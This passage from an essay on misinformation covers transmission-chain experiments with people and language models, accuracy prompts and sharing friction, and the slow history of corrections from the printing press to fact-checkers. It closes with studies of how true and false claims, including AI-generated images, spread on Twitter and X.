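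Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, applied the method to news about a health risk. They ran 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. The last conversation contained only three of them, all distorted, and two that participants had added along the way.

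The chains also grew less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first conversation was missing from another's, rising to 87% by the tenth. One chain came to focus on breastfeeding and another on Greenpeace protests.

Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. According to curves fitted by Moussaïd and colleagues, by the tenth position in the chain the number of alarming statements had fallen to about 24% of the number at the first position, and the number of reassuring ones to 11%. A message that began evenly balanced would therefore end up about 69% alarming. This slant influenced listeners, and speakers shifted the message towards their own opinion before passing it on. In simulations based on these findings, even a neutral message could push a like-minded group further towards the view it already held.

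Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether the original information could undo the drift in messages passed from person to person. They ran 14 chains of written messages, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. The sixth person in one branch received only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person in the other also received the balanced articles that the first person had read. Those who saw the articles distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for those who did not. But on nuclear energy, where messages had grown steadily more negative, the articles produced no significant drop in negativity. Seven chains are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result suggests that people can get the facts right and still pass on a slanted selection of them.

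These experiments count against the idea that delay filters claims, at least for claims that spread by retelling. Each step takes time and adds another opportunity for error, and nobody in the chain can check anything. Chains can improve when people are able to test what they are told. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next. The chains improved almost as fast as individuals with unlimited lives, because every player could try out the advice before passing it on. In the terms of Rogers's paradox, these players were testers, while the people in the triclosan chains were copiers.

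Reposting copies a claim word for word, so although it is faster than word of mouth, it avoids the errors that retelling introduces. It also preserves any falsehood in the original, but checkers then have a fixed text, and one correction can cover every copy. *From Storytelling to Facebook* compared retelling with sharing. In the first experiment, 1,080 people retold short stories in chains of three. In the second, people only said whether they would share the stories. Negative versions did better than neutral ones in both experiments, but threatening versions did better only in retelling. This suggests that some of the preferences found in Bartlett's tradition come from memory and matter less when sharing takes one click.

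### Chains of language models

AI reintroduces retelling, since one model may summarise an article, another may rewrite the summary, and a chatbot may answer a question from the result. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023), Acerbi and Stubbersfield had ChatGPT repeatedly summarise material from earlier experiments with people. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* notes that many of the human preferences reappeared, including those for negative, social and stereotypical content. This is probably because models learn from human writing.

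*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* found that human retellers also invented more new material than ChatGPT and sometimes switched to another character's point of view. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, found that repeated copying by language models can pull texts towards attractors, which are forms that texts approach wherever they start. This pull resembles Sperber's account of human culture. It was stronger for a text's toxicity than for its length.

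In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 successive calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call told the model to share the important parts with the next agent. They repeated the whole process 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts and phrases they tracked survived. Nearly all the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the text settled at about 50 words.

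The name of the city always survived, but percentages, quotations and hedges mostly disappeared, and half were gone within one to three steps. This matters for correction because checking a claim requires knowing who said it and on what evidence. Yet human readers rated texts that had been through the chains as more credible and polished than the originals, while remembering fewer of the facts.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions started 4.8 points apart and finished 0.6 apart, all close to 4.4. The chains made tentative claims firmer and toned down exaggerated ones. This improves a wild rumour but makes a preliminary finding sound more certain than the evidence justifies. Disagreement also faded, and on average fewer than one of the three viewpoints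 in a text about data privacy survived.

| | Chains of people discussing triclosan | Chains of Gemini passing on text |
|---|---|---|
| Length of chain | Up to 10 people | 100 steps |
| Information surviving | 3 of 30 pieces in a typical chain | 8.8 of 26 on average |
| Tone | More negative | Emotion muted, confidence moderate |
| Separate chains | Grew less alike | Versions with different certainty grew more alike |

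The models kept more than people did over far more steps, but the comparison favors the models because they had the previous text in front of them, while people had to talk from memory. Results also differ on emotion. Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that negative details lasted, while Ghafouri and Ferrara found that strong feeling faded. Both could be true if a model keeps the bad news but reports it in calmer language.

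Instructions also have a large effect. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for "the important parts", which encourages a model to leave things out. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which a chain of 15 AI agents had passed on a message with little distortion. The original instructions told the agents to be accurate, and when the researchers removed them, the message drifted from its source significantly faster. Developers can therefore reduce this kind of error with little effort, for instance by telling a model to keep sources and hedges, or by having each model use the original document instead of the last summary.

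The convergence between chatbots' versions is harder to remove. Errors in human chains tend to differ, so someone who hears two versions of a rumour has reason to doubt both. If many chatbots shorten a report in the same way, their versions will agree and seem to confirm one another.

### Making people pause

Delay can also help individuals judge claims by giving them time to think. Bago, Rand and Pennycook tested this in *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020), with 1,635 people recruited online. Participants first judged each news headline under time pressure while holding something else in memory. They could then reconsider with no time limit. People believed false headlines less after reconsidering, while their belief in true headlines stayed about the same. Political bias did not grow, contrary to some psychologists' theory that people use extra thinking time to defend their own side.

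In *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false can help reduce the sharing of false news* (2020), Lisa Fazio studied people's willingness to share headlines rather than their belief in them. She asked some participants to explain how they knew that a headline was true or false before saying how likely they were to share it. They became less willing to share false headlines and no less willing to share true ones. Fazio did not test a pause on its own, so explaining may have had more effect than pausing.

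A lighter intervention is to remind people to think about accuracy. Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (2022). Reminders cut people's stated willingness to share false headlines by 10% relative to a control group and had little effect on their willingness to share true ones.

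Effects on real platforms are smaller. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024), Lin, Garro and colleagues showed similar reminders as advertisements to Facebook and Twitter users. In the Facebook trial of 33 million people, the reminder made those who had shared misinformation in the previous week 2.6% less likely to do so in the next hour. On Twitter, where users saw three reminders a day for more than a week, the reduction was between 3.7% and 6.3%. People in laboratory experiments give the headlines their full attention and often see as many false ones as true ones, whereas platform users may scroll past the reminder, and most of what they see is not false news.

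Small reductions can still add up over many rounds of retelling. In the earlier example, after ten rounds, a catchy falsehood reached about six new people for every one that a dull truth reached. A reminder that cut the falsehood's retelling by 10% in each round would lower that ratio to about two to one, and a 2.6% cut would lower it to nearly five to one. Both figures assume that everyone sees the reminder and that nobody gets used to it.

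Friction that applies to all posts works differently. In October 2020, before the US presidential election, Twitter began prompting users to add a comment before reposting. According to the company, plain reposts fell by 23% and posts with comments rose by 26%, so sharing fell by 20% overall. Single words made up 45% of the additional comments. Twitter concluded that the prompt had not led people to add context, and dropped it that December. Because the change applied to everyone, there was no control group, and the election may have affected the figures.

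A 20% cut in all retelling would make the falsehood in the example slowly die out, because each hearer would tell 0.96 people instead of 1.2. But each hearer of the truth would tell only 0.8 people instead of one, so after ten rounds its new audience would have shrunk by about 90%. The falsehood would still have six new hearers for every new hearer of the truth. General friction gives checkers more time, but it doesn't by itself make the mix of claims more accurate.

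In 2021, TikTok reported that adding friction to selected videos, through a warning label and a prompt to reconsider before sharing, had reduced sharing of those videos by 24%. Other videos can be shared as usual, but the label appears only after fact-checkers have looked at a video and failed to verify it, so anyone who shares it before then sees neither the label nor the prompt.

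## The historical record from print to the first fact-checkers

Laboratory groups disband after an hour or two, too soon to set up a journal or a corrections desk, but societies have had time to build such institutions. Printing, the telegraph and mass-circulation newspapers each made claims travel faster or farther, and new ways of catching errors came later, sometimes centuries later.

### Print and the witch-hunters' handbook

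Scribes who copied books by hand added mistakes with each copy. Printing with movable type, which began in Europe around 1450, gave hundreds of readers the same text. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*, the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argues that this allowed learning to advance rapidly. In a passage reproduced by A Working Library, she writes that sixteenth-century scholars first duplicated the achievements of the ancient Greeks and soon surpassed them, because each published scheme "remained available for correction, development, and refinement". When readers have the same map, someone in another country can report a mistake, and the printer can list it on an errata page or fix it in the next edition. The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius asked readers of his 1570 atlas for corrections and kept revising it.

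Adrian Johns rejected most of this in *The Nature of the Book*. In Peter Stallybrass's summary, Johns argued that printed books were no more fixed, reliable or standardised than manuscripts, and often sold in small numbers to narrow groups. On this view, print became reliable only when people policed it. The lecture slides *The Coming of Print, Authority and Subversion, and the Industrial Revolution* (2018) quote Johns on the guild that Venice's book trade formed in 1549, about eighty years after printing reached the city, and on the privileges and licences that governments introduced. These controls did more to protect printers' profits and rulers' authority than to catch factual errors.

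Eisenstein and Johns could both be right if print made correction easier but somebody still had to organise it. Print preserved errors as effectively as discoveries. In 1487 the friar Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a handbook for hunting witches. Europeans had believed in witches for centuries, but trials had been sporadic. Kramer described witches as a satanic conspiracy and told judges how to interrogate and convict them, including by torture. The book carried a papal bull and an endorsement from Cologne's theologians, so the gatekeepers of its day seemed to have approved it. By 1650, printers in nine cities had produced 28 editions. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

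About a quarter of 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire held at least one witch trial. A city was more likely to hold its first trial in the years after new editions of the *Malleus* appeared, and also when nearby cities had recently held trials. Nobody knows who bought the book, and bad harvests, religious conflict and weak government may also have encouraged trials, so we cannot tell from these patterns how many trials the book caused.

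People had generations to test the theory as it spread, but they tested it in trials where suspects confessed under torture, so the trials seemed to confirm it. Neighbouring cities took the convictions as evidence rather than as a local failure, and started their own trials. Critics also used print. The physician Johann Weyer published a long attack on the persecution in 1563, 76 years after Kramer's *Malleus*, yet printers issued fifteen more editions of the *Malleus* between 1574 and 1620.

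### The telegraph and the false armistice

Before the telegraph, true news was often too slow to be useful. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty on 24 December 1814, but word took about seven weeks to reach Washington, and the two armies fought the Battle of New Orleans in the meantime. The telegraph removed such delays, but some people thought it also left no time for checking. In August 1858, the month the first transatlantic cable opened, a *New York Times* editorial called telegraphic news "too fast for the truth".

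On 7 November 1918, newspapers famously announced the end of the First World War four days early. Germany had ordered a local ceasefire so that its delegates could cross the front line to negotiate. According to The Baron's *Reuters and the False Armistice of 7 November 1918*, US Army investigators concluded that officers had intercepted the message and mistaken the ceasefire for a general one. The story reached the American Embassy in Paris, and then Admiral Henry Wilson, who commanded US naval forces in France from Brest. Wilson told Roy Howard, president of the United Press news agency, who cabled it to New York.

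The cable was supposed to go through several checks. French censors had kept the story out of the Paris newspapers, but the censors in Brest believed the admiral and went out to celebrate. The agency also required approval from its foreign editor, who was in Paris, so Howard added the editor's name to the cable. According to The New York Sun's *A False Armistice*, the agency's manager in New York assumed that the editor had seen the story, and American military censors assumed that their French counterparts had passed it. The Americans approved it within three minutes. As in the marble example, each person relied on someone else's judgement, but here some of those judgements were never made.

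Britain received the news separately, through Reuters, and most editors trusted it because of the agency's reputation. All times in the table are in New York time, five hours behind London and Paris.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00 am | The US Secretary of State, who has heard the same rumour, asks Paris to confirm it |
| Soon after 11:00 am | Reuters' bulletin reaches some British newspapers |
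| By 11:25 am | Reuters tells newspapers to cancel the bulletin |
| Shortly before noon | Howard's cable reaches New York |
| About 1:00 pm | Trading stops on the New York Stock Exchange and crowds fill the streets |
| 2:15 pm | The *Evening Sun* obtains an official denial |
| 4:00 pm | The Secretary of State issues a public denial |

Reuters had therefore withdrawn the story in London before Howard's version reached New York. Secretary of State Robert Lansing (1918) had asked in *The Secretary of State to the Special Representative (House)* when the government could publish the news, so he was still waiting for confirmation when United Press released it. At 4 pm, Lansing (1918) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Sharp)* that the story was unfounded and asked why the censor had passed it.

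Reuters cancelled its bulletin in less than half an hour, but some evening papers had printed it within minutes, and in many parts of Britain the warnings never caught up with the report. In New York, crowds tore up newspapers that carried the denial, while newsboys sold the earlier editions into the evening. According to American Heritage's *An Early Armistice* (2026), Howard sent a second, less confident cable, but US officials had the naval censor stop it, so his New York office remained confident in the first.

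Cabot Ward, an American intelligence chief in Paris, had doubted the rumour that morning. He knew that the German delegates had left Berlin only the previous evening, and he doubted that they could have crossed the ruined roads and signed anything. Stewart (2023), in *G-2 Tracks Origins of the False Armistice (9 NOV 1918)*, describes how Ward warned his commander at once and traced the mistake within two days. But Ward reported his doubts through army channels, so they did not reach the newspapers, where they were needed.

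How long an error lasts depends heavily on whether events expose it. The false report led to brawls and accidents that killed several people, and many collieries in South Wales had to close because miners stayed away. But it was short-lived, because the fighting continued and everyone soon knew it. The *Malleus* spread much more slowly and misled people for far longer.

### Why referees came late

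Scientific journals began to appear in 1665. Henry Oldenburg, who founded the *Philosophical Transactions* in London, kept tight personal control of the journal. A popular but mistaken story is that he began peer review in 1665 by sending papers to experts before printing them. The historian Melinda Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, traces this story to a 1971 sociology paper that misinterpreted or misdated some of his letters.

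Outside criticism brought the first big change. In 1751 the botanist John Hill published a book mocking the journal's weakest papers, including one on catching waterfowl by wading up to the neck with a pot over one's head. The following year, the Royal Society took over the journal and had a committee choose the papers. The committee wanted to protect the Society's reputation but did not vouch for what it printed. From 1752 until 1957, a notice in the journal left responsibility for the facts with the authors.

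Written referee reports followed in 1831, when the polymath William Whewell proposed that two fellows review each paper and publish a signed report. He and the other referee disagreed so strongly about the first paper that they struggled to write a report both would sign. The Society soon made the reports confidential and used them to decide what to print. At first, referees were meant to warn editors of anything embarrassing, not necessarily to judge whether the findings were true. As journals multiplied, the physiologist Michael Foster complained of "veritable sewage thrown into the pure stream of science", and scientists increasingly saw the referee as a gatekeeper for the whole literature.

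Many journals still preferred speed. The French Academy of Sciences founded its weekly *Comptes rendus* in 1835 and decided against outside reports because they would delay publication. *Nature* did not use outside referees systematically until 1973, according to Baldwin's *The Rise of Peer Review* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2018). At *Science*, the editorial board did all the refereeing until the 1950s, when its members complained about assessing hundreds of technical papers and began sending them to outside experts. With more people sharing the work, the journal could check more papers.

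According to Baldwin, scientists came to regard peer review as essential because of a struggle over public money in the United States. Workload does not explain the change. In the 1970s, members of Congress attacked research grants they considered frivolous and demanded more control. Scientists replied that only other experts could judge research, and at hearings in 1975 witnesses called such review indispensable. Routine peer review arrived three centuries after the first scientific journals, largely for reasons unrelated to any increase in error.

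Referees could catch errors and also delay good work. In 1936 the *Physical Review* sent a referee a paper in which Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen argued that gravitational waves do not exist. Einstein angrily withdrew it, but the referee was right, and Einstein had changed the conclusion by the time another journal published the paper. Twenty years earlier, referees for the Royal Society of London had advised withdrawing a paper in which the statistician R. A. Fisher introduced variance, now a basic measure in statistics. The Finch and Pea's *Peer reviewers rejected Fisher's paper that defined variance* (2013) quotes a history of genetics according to which Fisher finished the paper by June 1916 and published it in Edinburgh in October 1918, paying part of the cost himself.

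### Taking back a printed claim

Scientists were withdrawing claims long before journals used referees. In Retraction Watch's *What did retractions look like in the 17th century?* (2016), the historian Alex Csiszar discusses a 1684 notice in which William Molyneux took back statements about the properties of a stone. Benjamin Wilson reconsidered his 1750 conclusions about electricity after Benjamin Franklin's discoveries, and abandoned them in *Explanation of the Leyden experiment* in 1756. Both men withdrew an opinion but left the original publication in place.

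Withdrawing an entire paper was rare and difficult. In 1889 the journal *Acta Mathematica* awarded a prize to Henri Poincaré for work on how three bodies move under gravity. The journal had begun distributing the paper when a sub-editor's question led Poincaré to discover a serious mistake in it. The editor wrote to mathematicians asking them to return their copies and keep quiet about the mistake. Few copies had gone out, so the editor largely succeeded, and Poincaré published a heavily revised version a year later. Because the journal hid the error, anyone who had relied on the first version without receiving a letter would not have known about it.

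Retractions in the modern sense became more common only after the Second World War, especially in the 1960s and 1970s. Csiszar links both retractions and peer review to scientists' wish to show they were accountable for public funding. Before then, specialists probably knew which papers in their field were unsound but felt no need to announce it, so readers who didn't know any specialists had to trust what was printed.

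### Newspaper corrections and fact-checkers

In September 1690, Benjamin Harris printed the first newspaper in what later became the United States. According to Gateway Journalism Review's *Mistakes happen, but how do we tell the readers?*, he promised to correct any material mistake in the next issue. The colonial authorities shut the paper down before a second issue appeared. Later newspapers printed corrections in various styles and places until 1972, when the *New York Times* adopted a standard format. The Online News Association reports that the paper put all its corrections on page A2 and that other news organisations soon followed.

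Magazines developed a separate practice of checking articles before publication. *Time* employed checkers from the 1920s, and *The New Yorker* set up its own checking department later that decade. As weeklies, they had days to verify an article, while daily newspapers often had only hours. Political fact-checkers instead publish verdicts on what politicians have already said. American newspapers began examining campaign advertisements regularly in the early 1990s. FactCheck.org started in 2003, and PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker followed in 2007. These organisations had their own staff and audience, so correcting a claim no longer depended on the outlet that had carried it.

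Corrections columns covered few of newspapers' errors. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher, studied ten US daily newspapers before social media became a major source of news. As Slate reported, his team collected 3,600 locally produced stories and asked a main source in each whether the facts were right. About 69% replied, and they identified 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories, about half of the stories assessed. The newspapers had corrected 23 of the 1,220 stories, or just under 2%. No paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

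Most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong age or job title, and Maier took the sources' word for what was wrong. Some of the uncorrected stories may therefore have been accurate, and many others hardly needed a correction. But newspapers also rarely made corrections when sources complained. Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that sources had reported errors in 130 of the stories, and that these complaints led to only four corrections. A lack of complaints was therefore not the main obstacle, because if every source had complained and newspapers had responded at the same rate, they would still have corrected only about 38 of the 1,220 stories, or 3%.

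A newsroom can publish more corrections because it is becoming more careful. The *New York Times* published an average of one a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004, after making it easier to report errors by email and telephone. When National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in a month as in the previous two years. Neither organisation can have become that much less accurate so quickly. Maier's method of asking sources measures coverage better because it does not rely on the newspaper to notice its own mistakes. It also shows how low coverage was before generative AI, at least for routine errors in local news.

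### Did slow eras filter better?

Slow communication let some errors last for centuries. In the second century, the Greek physician Galen, who dissected animals, described a network of blood vessels at the base of the human brain that humans do not have. Physicians taught this for more than a thousand years, until sixteenth-century anatomists rejected it. Slow communication also delayed corrections. The Donation of Constantine, a document in which a Roman emperor supposedly gave the pope authority over much of the western empire, was an eighth-century forgery. The scholar Lorenzo Valla exposed it in 1440, partly by showing that its Latin belonged to a later period, but copying by hand was slow, and his argument reached a wide audience only after printers published it in the early sixteenth century.

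These cases show that slowness does not reliably remove errors, but we cannot infer from them how often it did. To measure how well it filtered claims, we would need to know what share of false claims and what share of true ones it removed. But falsehoods that people soon dropped and truths that never spread left few records. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in 1866, and most biologists overlooked them until others reached similar results in 1900. We know about Mendel because of that rediscovery, and cannot count similar discoveries that nobody repeated.

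This is a case of survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a process only by what came through it. Suppose an era produces 500 true claims and 500 false ones, and slow communication loses 90% of each, leaving 50 true and 50 false. Later scholars discredit 40 of the false ones, and libraries stop buying the books that contain them. Slow communication removed true and false claims at the same rate, but a modern reader who finds 50 true claims and 10 false ones may credit it with the sorting that later scholars did.

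The bias can also run the other way. Historians write about witch trials and famous forgeries because they did great damage or lasted a long time. If slow communication stopped thousands of village rumours from spreading, most would have left no trace. The surviving record is therefore not enough to determine whether past societies were better at filtering claims.

### How long institutions took to develop

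The record is more useful for establishing when institutions began, because they left rules, minutes and publications. People often thought of a way to correct claims long before it became routine.

| Practice | Early example | Became common | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from outside referees | 1831, Royal Society | 1970s | 140 years |
| Withdrawing a whole scientific paper | 1889, *Acta Mathematica* | 1960s and 1970s | 80 years |
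| Printing newspaper corrections | 1690, promised by Benjamin Harris | After 1972, in a standard format | 280 years |

These gaps do not measure how quickly societies respond to a flood of errors, because for much of the time editors saw no need for the practice. When pressure came, it was often from disputes over reputation or public money. Institutions could change faster when somebody forced them to. The Royal Society's journal had run for 86 years without a committee to select its papers, but the Society reorganised it within about a year of Hill's attack. The length of a gap also depends on which early example we choose. The gap for newspaper corrections falls to about 140 years if we count from the first mass-circulation papers of the 1830s.

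This history suggests that institutions that correct false claims may not appear soon after a new technology, and that reliable checking requires someone with a reason to pay for it. We cannot use it to predict how long society will take to adapt to AI, because printing and the telegraph mainly made it easier to distribute claims that people had written, while AI can also write claims and help to check them. Even within a single period, the evidence could be mixed. Someone judging print in 1600 could have cited Ortelius's atlas, which readers had helped to improve, or the *Malleus*, which printers were still reissuing more than a century after it first appeared.

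## How far and how fast false claims travel online

Social media platforms record the time of every repost and the account that made it, so researchers can trace the spread of a claim more closely than historians can trace the spread of the *Malleus*. They can count how many people passed the claim on and how soon, but they still have to decide which claims to include and whose judgment to use on whether each one is true.

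### The Twitter study

In the best-known work of this kind, *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied fact-checked claims that circulated on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Their data consisted of 126,000 cascades, though people often describe them as 126,000 news stories. A cascade is the tree of reposts that grows from one original post. The cascades belonged to 2,448 separate rumours, of which 1,699 were false, 490 true and the rest mixed. About three million people took part.

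The researchers classified rumours using verdicts from six fact-checking websites, including Snopes and PolitiFact, which they converted to a five-point scale. They counted the bottom two points as false and the top two as true. Pairs of sites that had checked the same rumour agreed between 95% and 98% of the time, and no rumour was rated true by one site and false by another. To find the posts, they searched Twitter's archive for replies that linked to one of the six sites and traced each reply back to the post it answered. They also looked for other posts with the same picture, link or text.

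The researchers measured speed as the average number of minutes a cascade took to draw in a given number of users, counting only the cascades that got that far. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. That count includes only people who posted or reposted the claim, so many more would have seen it. The odds that a user would repost a false claim were also about 70% higher than for a true one, even after allowing for differences in the original posters' accounts. Automated accounts did not explain the gap, because they sped up true and false claims about equally.

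Few true claims reached 1,500 people. The largest true cascade had 1,649 users, against 46,895 for the largest false one, so the sixfold difference depends on a few true cascades that stopped growing soon after that point. According to the study's supplementary tables, about 61% of the false cascades and 75% of the true ones consisted of a single post that nobody reposted.

### Which claims got into the sample

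The study's maximum of 1,649 users for true news is suspiciously low, because reports of elections and celebrity deaths regularly drew far more reposts on Twitter. Those reports are missing because nobody doubted them, and fact-checkers have little reason to investigate a true claim unless somebody disputes it. They have good reason to investigate a false claim that is already popular. The study therefore compared popular false claims with true claims that people had doubted.

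Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ran rumour-detection software on three million tweets from 2016 and asked three students to check the rumours it found, leaving out any that the six fact-checking sites had covered. The students investigated 13,240 cascades and agreed on 90% of them. Falsehoods again spread farther and faster, so the result doesn't depend on which rumours the fact-checkers chose. But rumour-detection software would also pass over undisputed news, so the comparison is still between false and true rumours.

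The result can reverse depending on who chooses the claims. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) used posts that volunteers had assessed in Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes. Misleading posts received about 37% fewer reposts than accurate ones. Volunteers tended to pick posts from accounts with many followers, while professional fact-checkers more often picked posts from less influential users. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found the same reversal in later data, even after controlling for each account's influence. Neither sample represents everything people post, so we do not know whether false claims spread more than true ones on the platform as a whole.

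### What is left when cascades are the same size

Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false claims travelled through longer chains of reposts and spread more widely at each step. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the same data, comparing only true and false cascades with equal numbers of users, and found that the differences in shape almost disappeared. The false cascades were larger, and larger cascades are usually deeper and broader whatever they are about.

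The difference in size remains, and it could come from a fairly small difference in how readily people repost. The average false cascade had about 43 users and the average true one about 8. Everyone in a cascade except the first person joined because of somebody already in it. If each participant brings in r others on average, then

average size = 1 / (1 − r)

and r comes to 0.977 for false claims and 0.879 for true ones. A gap of about 10% in the rate of reposting thus goes with a fivefold gap in size.

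By the same arithmetic, modest interventions could have large effects. If accuracy reminders cut real reposting by the 10% seen in experiments, the average false cascade would shrink from 43 users to about 8. The 2.6% cut seen in the Facebook trial would shrink it to about 20. These estimates are optimistic because a few enormous cascades dominate the averages and may not respond as ordinary ones do.

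Ugander draws a similar lesson in Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021). Platforms could restrict accounts with huge followings or flag posts that have passed through long chains, but both would slow true and false news equally. He prefers measures that specifically make people less likely to repost false news. However, matching cascades by size does not correct for the true stories missing from the sample. If those stories were as infectious as the false rumours, the remaining difference would disappear too.

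Whether false claims travel faster also depends on how speed is measured. In *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022) used the same Twitter data to measure how long each user took to repost after the previous person in the chain. With other factors held equal, people took about 12% longer to repost false rumours. *Network Inference from a Mixture of Diffusion Models for Fake News Mitigation* (2020) also found longer gaps between posts in false cascades, using separate data.

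A false claim can spread faster than a true one even if each person takes longer to pass it on. Suppose everyone who receives a false claim passes it to three people after two hours, while everyone who receives a true one passes it to one person after one hour. After six hours, the false claim has reached 39 new people and the true one has reached six. For a fact-checker trying to get ahead of a rumour, the total number of people reached matters more than how quickly each person shares it.

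### Do crowds weed out false rumours?

Pröllochs and Feuerriegel found that reposts in the 126,000 cascades generally drew fewer further reposts the further they were from the original, but that this decline was weaker for false rumours. With about one and a half extra steps down the chain, further reposting fell by 27% for true rumours and by only 12% for false ones. If people tested claims before passing them on, false rumours should have lost momentum faster. The researchers attribute the difference to herding, as in the marble example, since users can see that others have already shared a post. Another possible explanation is that false rumours travel far down a chain only when they appeal to strangers, in which case later users would like them for the same reason as earlier ones.

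Rumours spread less as they aged, and false ones slowed slightly more than true ones. When a rumour was about seven weeks older, reposts of it drew 7.8% fewer further reposts if it was false and 4.0% fewer if it was true. This gives some support to the idea that delay helps filter out false claims, but the effect is far too slow to help most readers, because half the reposts of false rumours happened within about 12 hours of the original post.

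People may repost claims without trying to judge whether they are true. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) compares sharing to gossip, which people pass on to amuse or impress each other or to show which side they are on. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false rumours differed more than true ones from what users had recently seen, and drew replies expressing more surprise and disgust. Both traits make for good gossip. In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) likewise found that emotional wording accounts for some of the difference in spread between true and false rumours. On this view, a repost is weak evidence that somebody believes a claim, and a large number of reposts doesn't mean that many people have checked it.

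### AI-made images and videos on X

All of these cascades predate generative AI. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes CONVEX, the largest collection of newer cases. It contains 152,266 pairs, each made up of a post on X and a Community Note that labels the post's image or video misleading. The notes date from January 2021 to January 2026. The researchers used keywords and an AI model to sort the posts into real media with a false caption or context, edited media, and AI-generated media.

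To measure popularity, they added up each post's reposts, likes and replies, and counted the top 1% each month as viral. They then divided each category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts. A ratio above 1 means posts in that category go viral more often than posts overall.

| Type of post | Share of posts | Viral ratio | Median hours to first note | Posts with a note on which raters reached a verdict |
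|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned image | 60.2% | 0.91 | 9.4 | 28.4% |
| Edited image | 23.3% | 1.02 | 8.5 | 30.4% |
| AI-generated image | 16.3% | 1.56 | 11.7 | 30.5% |
| Miscaptioned video | 75.6% | 0.97 | 9.1 | 29.5% |
| Edited video | 9.3% | 1.13 | 9.8 | 29.9% |
| AI-generated video | 12.8% | 1.25 | 11.3 | 36.2% |

AI-generated posts were over-represented among viral ones, but miscaptioned real media were still far more common. If the ratios held throughout, AI would account for about 25% of viral image posts and 16% of viral video posts, compared with about 55% and 73% for miscaptioned media. The monthly ratios are noisy because only about 20 of the roughly 2,000 image posts each month count as viral, so three or four popular AI images can change the result.

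AI-generated posts received their first note about two hours later than miscaptioned ones. Once a note was written, raters agreed more readily on the AI-generated posts, at least for videos. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws make it easier to prove a video is AI-generated than to settle a dispute over context. That advantage may not last, since they also found that software detectors and general-purpose AI models had become steadily worse at telling newer AI images from real ones.

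Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) applied a stricter test in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*. They included only posts with a note that raters had found helpful, a total of 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025. An AI model read the notes and identified 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) as AI-generated. These received 17% more reposts and 40% more views than other misleading posts. After the researchers adjusted for topic, media type and account size, the differences were 16% for reposts and 12% for views.

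The AI posts also seemed less dangerous than other misleading posts. Nearly 19% were about entertainment, compared with 10% of the others. The model rated 77% of the AI posts as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others, and 38% as low in potential harm, compared with 28%. It rated about 5% of each group as highly harmful.

Both studies include only posts that users flagged, which could make AI images look more viral than they are. Suppose AI images and miscaptioned photographs spread equally well, but users flag a photograph once 10,000 people have seen it and an AI image only after 50,000. The flagged AI images would then look more popular, because those with fewer viewers never entered the data. The delay before the first note makes this plausible. Selection could also explain why AI posts seem hard to believe, since a fake that fools everybody gets no note. The two results are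 also not fully independent, because both teams used Community Notes data and labeled posts with versions of the same AI model, Google's Gemma 3.

Evidence from elsewhere is more limited. *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) grouped 5,660 Reddit posts into cascades of linked posts. Cascades that software labelled both misleading and AI-generated averaged 27 posts, compared with fewer than three for those labelled only misleading. However, the misinformation labels matched human reviewers' judgements only about 80% of the time. The paper also reports that the misleading AI-generated cascades were unusually deep, but this is largely because the method joined each post to the one before it unless Reddit recorded a different source.

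### What Full Fact found about harm

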